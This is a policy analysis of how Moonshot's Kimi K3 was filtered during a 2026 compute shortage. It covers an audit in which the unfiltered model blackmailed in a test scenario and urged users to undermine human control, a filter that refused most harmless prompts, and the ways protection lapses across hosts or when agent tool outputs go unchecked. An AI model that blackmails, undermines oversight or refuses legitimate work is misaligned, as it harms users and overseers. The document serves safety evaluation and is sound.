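Two government institutes, UK AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, tested K3 around the start of the pause. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days after Moonshot closed subscriptions and four days before it released the weights. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carrying out simulated attacks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

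The result is poor evidence that Moonshot had weakened a filter, although the institutes presumably used a version that Moonshot was hosting, where a filter could have intervened. K3 was a week old, so nobody had an earlier result to compare it with. CAISI found the same weakness in Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and also found that it blocked fewer questions about sensitive biology than the American models used for comparison. Chinese rules also give labs little reason to filter requests about cyberattacks, so Moonshot may never have built a filter for them.

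*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came closer in August to testing the filter itself. Agarwal sent prompts to K3 on Moonshot's service, with the filter active, and to the published weights, with no filter, on servers run by Together, an American hosting company. The table gives the main differences.

| Measure | Moonshot's service | Weights hosted by Together |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless prompts | 70% | 4.0% |
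| Refused unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmful behaviour in a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade a user to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of the harmless prompts in the first row, and to 93.1% of the harmless questions in a set about hazardous biology. Agarwal attributes the empty replies to the filter, not the model. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a test that uses innocent questions containing alarming words, so the filter would block a much smaller share of everyday messages.

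These results suggest that Moonshot ran a strict filter in the weeks after it suspended subscriptions. It also seems to have blocked biology questions far more widely than Chinese rules require. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar problem in the same audit, where Anthropic's service blocked 757 of the 1,273 biology questions.

Server overload seems a less likely cause of the empty replies, because it would affect harmless and unsafe prompts about equally often and normally produces an explicit error. According to Moonshot's documentation, the filter should also produce an error, but Agarwal reached the service through OpenRouter, which may have changed the response.

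The other rows are harder to interpret. K3 wrote out its reasoning on Moonshot's service but not on Together's, which alone could change its behavior in the blackmail and persuasion tests. Agarwal also worked alone, and the XSTest figures in the audit's appendix are hard to reconcile with those in the main text. Despite these problems, the large gap in empty replies is probably real, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

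A strict filter in August doesn't rule out an earlier reduction, either. Moonshot could have checked fewer messages during the worst days in July and restored full coverage before the audit. Heavy blocking also doesn't prove that the filter was large or needed much compute. Uber's engineers found that a smaller guard can block many more legitimate requests than a larger one, and a crude keyword list would also reject many innocent questions that contain alarming words.

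### When the model moves to another host

Users who switch to another provider during a shortage may get different filtering, as the difference between Moonshot and Together shows. Moonshot's filter doesn't come with K3's weights, so another company that hosts the model has to supply its own filter or do without.

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, eight days after suspending subscriptions. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anyone Moonshot had turned away could therefore use the same model elsewhere without paying more per token.

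This movement is part of the business case for publishing weights. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that publishing them lets a lab like Moonshot benefit from computing capacity other companies have built. Moonshot had planned the release before the pause, so it wasn't an emergency response to the shortage.

Protection can therefore fall without any change to the filter, as when DeepSeek's limits pushed users towards its API. Platforms that connect developers to several hosts could cause this without the developer noticing. If such a platform switches to a second host because the first is overloaded, the developer's requests may stop going through a filter.

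Some protection remains after the move because K3's trained refusals come with the weights. On Together's servers, the model still refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts. It also resisted a standard set of jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o did.

Some hosts filter chats themselves. UCloud, a Chinese cloud company that offers models from several developers, lists errors in its *Error Codes* for chats that trigger its checks for sensitive words and compliance. Chinese hosts that serve the mainland public have much the same legal duties as the labs, so users who go to China Telecom's cloud instead of Zhipu for GLM-5, which it sells access to according to a third-party list of coding plans, should still meet a filter. Users who go to an American host may not be filtered. In its model card for GLM-5.2, NVIDIA tells developers that testing and validation are essential for safety before deployment, which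 leaves much of that work to them.

Whether a lab can check requests also depends on whether the outside company lends its chips or sells the model itself. A partner responding to Zhipu's February appeal could add servers behind Zhipu's own API, which would let Zhipu check every request before passing it on. If the partner instead sold GLM-5 directly, Zhipu would never see the requests. CnTechPost's description of the appeal fits either arrangement. MiniMax may be an example of the first, because the response in Cloudflare's documentation contains MiniMax's own filter results, which suggests that Cloudflare forwards requests to MiniMax's service.

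Moonshot could use its K3 licence to require large hosts to filter. The licence obliges companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The clause that Willison quotes doesn't mention safeguards, and any agreements under it are private. Moonshot already has such partnerships. In a March 2026 post that Willison reproduced, it said that the coding tool Cursor used its earlier K2.5 model through the American host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial arrangement.

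Programmers are the users most likely to move, because many coding tools let them change hosts by editing a setting. Most people who chat in the Kimi app will probably wait or choose another app. When programmers leave Moonshot's service, the move may remove little protection against hacking requests, since the British and American institutes found that K3's safeguards didn't stop such work. It would remove more protection on biology, where Moonshot's filter blocked so much.

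### How coding agents add to a filter's work

Coding agents use far more tokens than chat users do. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that agents such as OpenClaw use tens or hundreds of times as many per task, according to Caixin. An agent reads files, runs commands, reads the results and calls the model again, usually sending the whole history each time.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, then calls the model 50 times, and each call adds 2,000 tokens. The conversation ends up 110,000 tokens long, as much text as 110 chats of 1,000 tokens. A guard model that saves its intermediate results between calls processes each of those tokens once. If it starts over at every call instead, it processes 12,000 tokens on the first call and 110,000 on the last, for a total of 3.05 million.

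The table shows the computation that three sizes of guard would need for this task, as a percentage of the main model's. The percentages hold if computation is proportional to active parameters and the main model always keeps its own intermediate results. Neither lab has said that it uses this kind of guard.

| Guard size | GLM-5, guard reads once | GLM-5, guard rereads | Kimi K3, guard reads once | Kimi K3, guard rereads |
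|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.5% | 42% | 0.6% | 16% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 277% | 3.8% | 107% |
| 8 billion | 20% | 555% | 7.7% | 213% |

If the guard reads everything once, agents don't change its relative overhead, because the main model's work grows just as fast, but the lab needs more chips for both. If the guard rereads, even a 4B guard would use more computation than K3. A lab that had installed a simple guard for its chat app and then launched a coding plan could have this problem without changing the filter.

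Moonshot could serve only about 4% more K3 traffic by switching off a 4-billion-parameter guard model that reads the text once. That is very little for a company that had just closed its subscriptions because requests far exceeded its forecasts. Zhipu would gain more, but its cap on new subscriptions had already failed to prevent overload.

Some agent tools also waste tokens. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting Claude Code subscribers use third-party tools such as OpenClaw, and Caixin attributes the losses on those users to the tools' inefficient handling of context. A lab that limits such tools reduces the load on both its main model and its filter without reducing protection. Zhipu's credits work similarly, since subscribers who send more tokens use up their allowance sooner.

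A lab could instead have the filter skip part of the text, for example by checking the programmer's instructions but not the files and command results that the agent sends back. This would greatly reduce the computation needed, because those files and results make up most of the tokens in a long task. But the filter would then miss hostile instructions hidden in a file, and it would check little of what the agent was doing. An agent can begin with an ordinary request to test a server and move on to attacking it 30 calls later.
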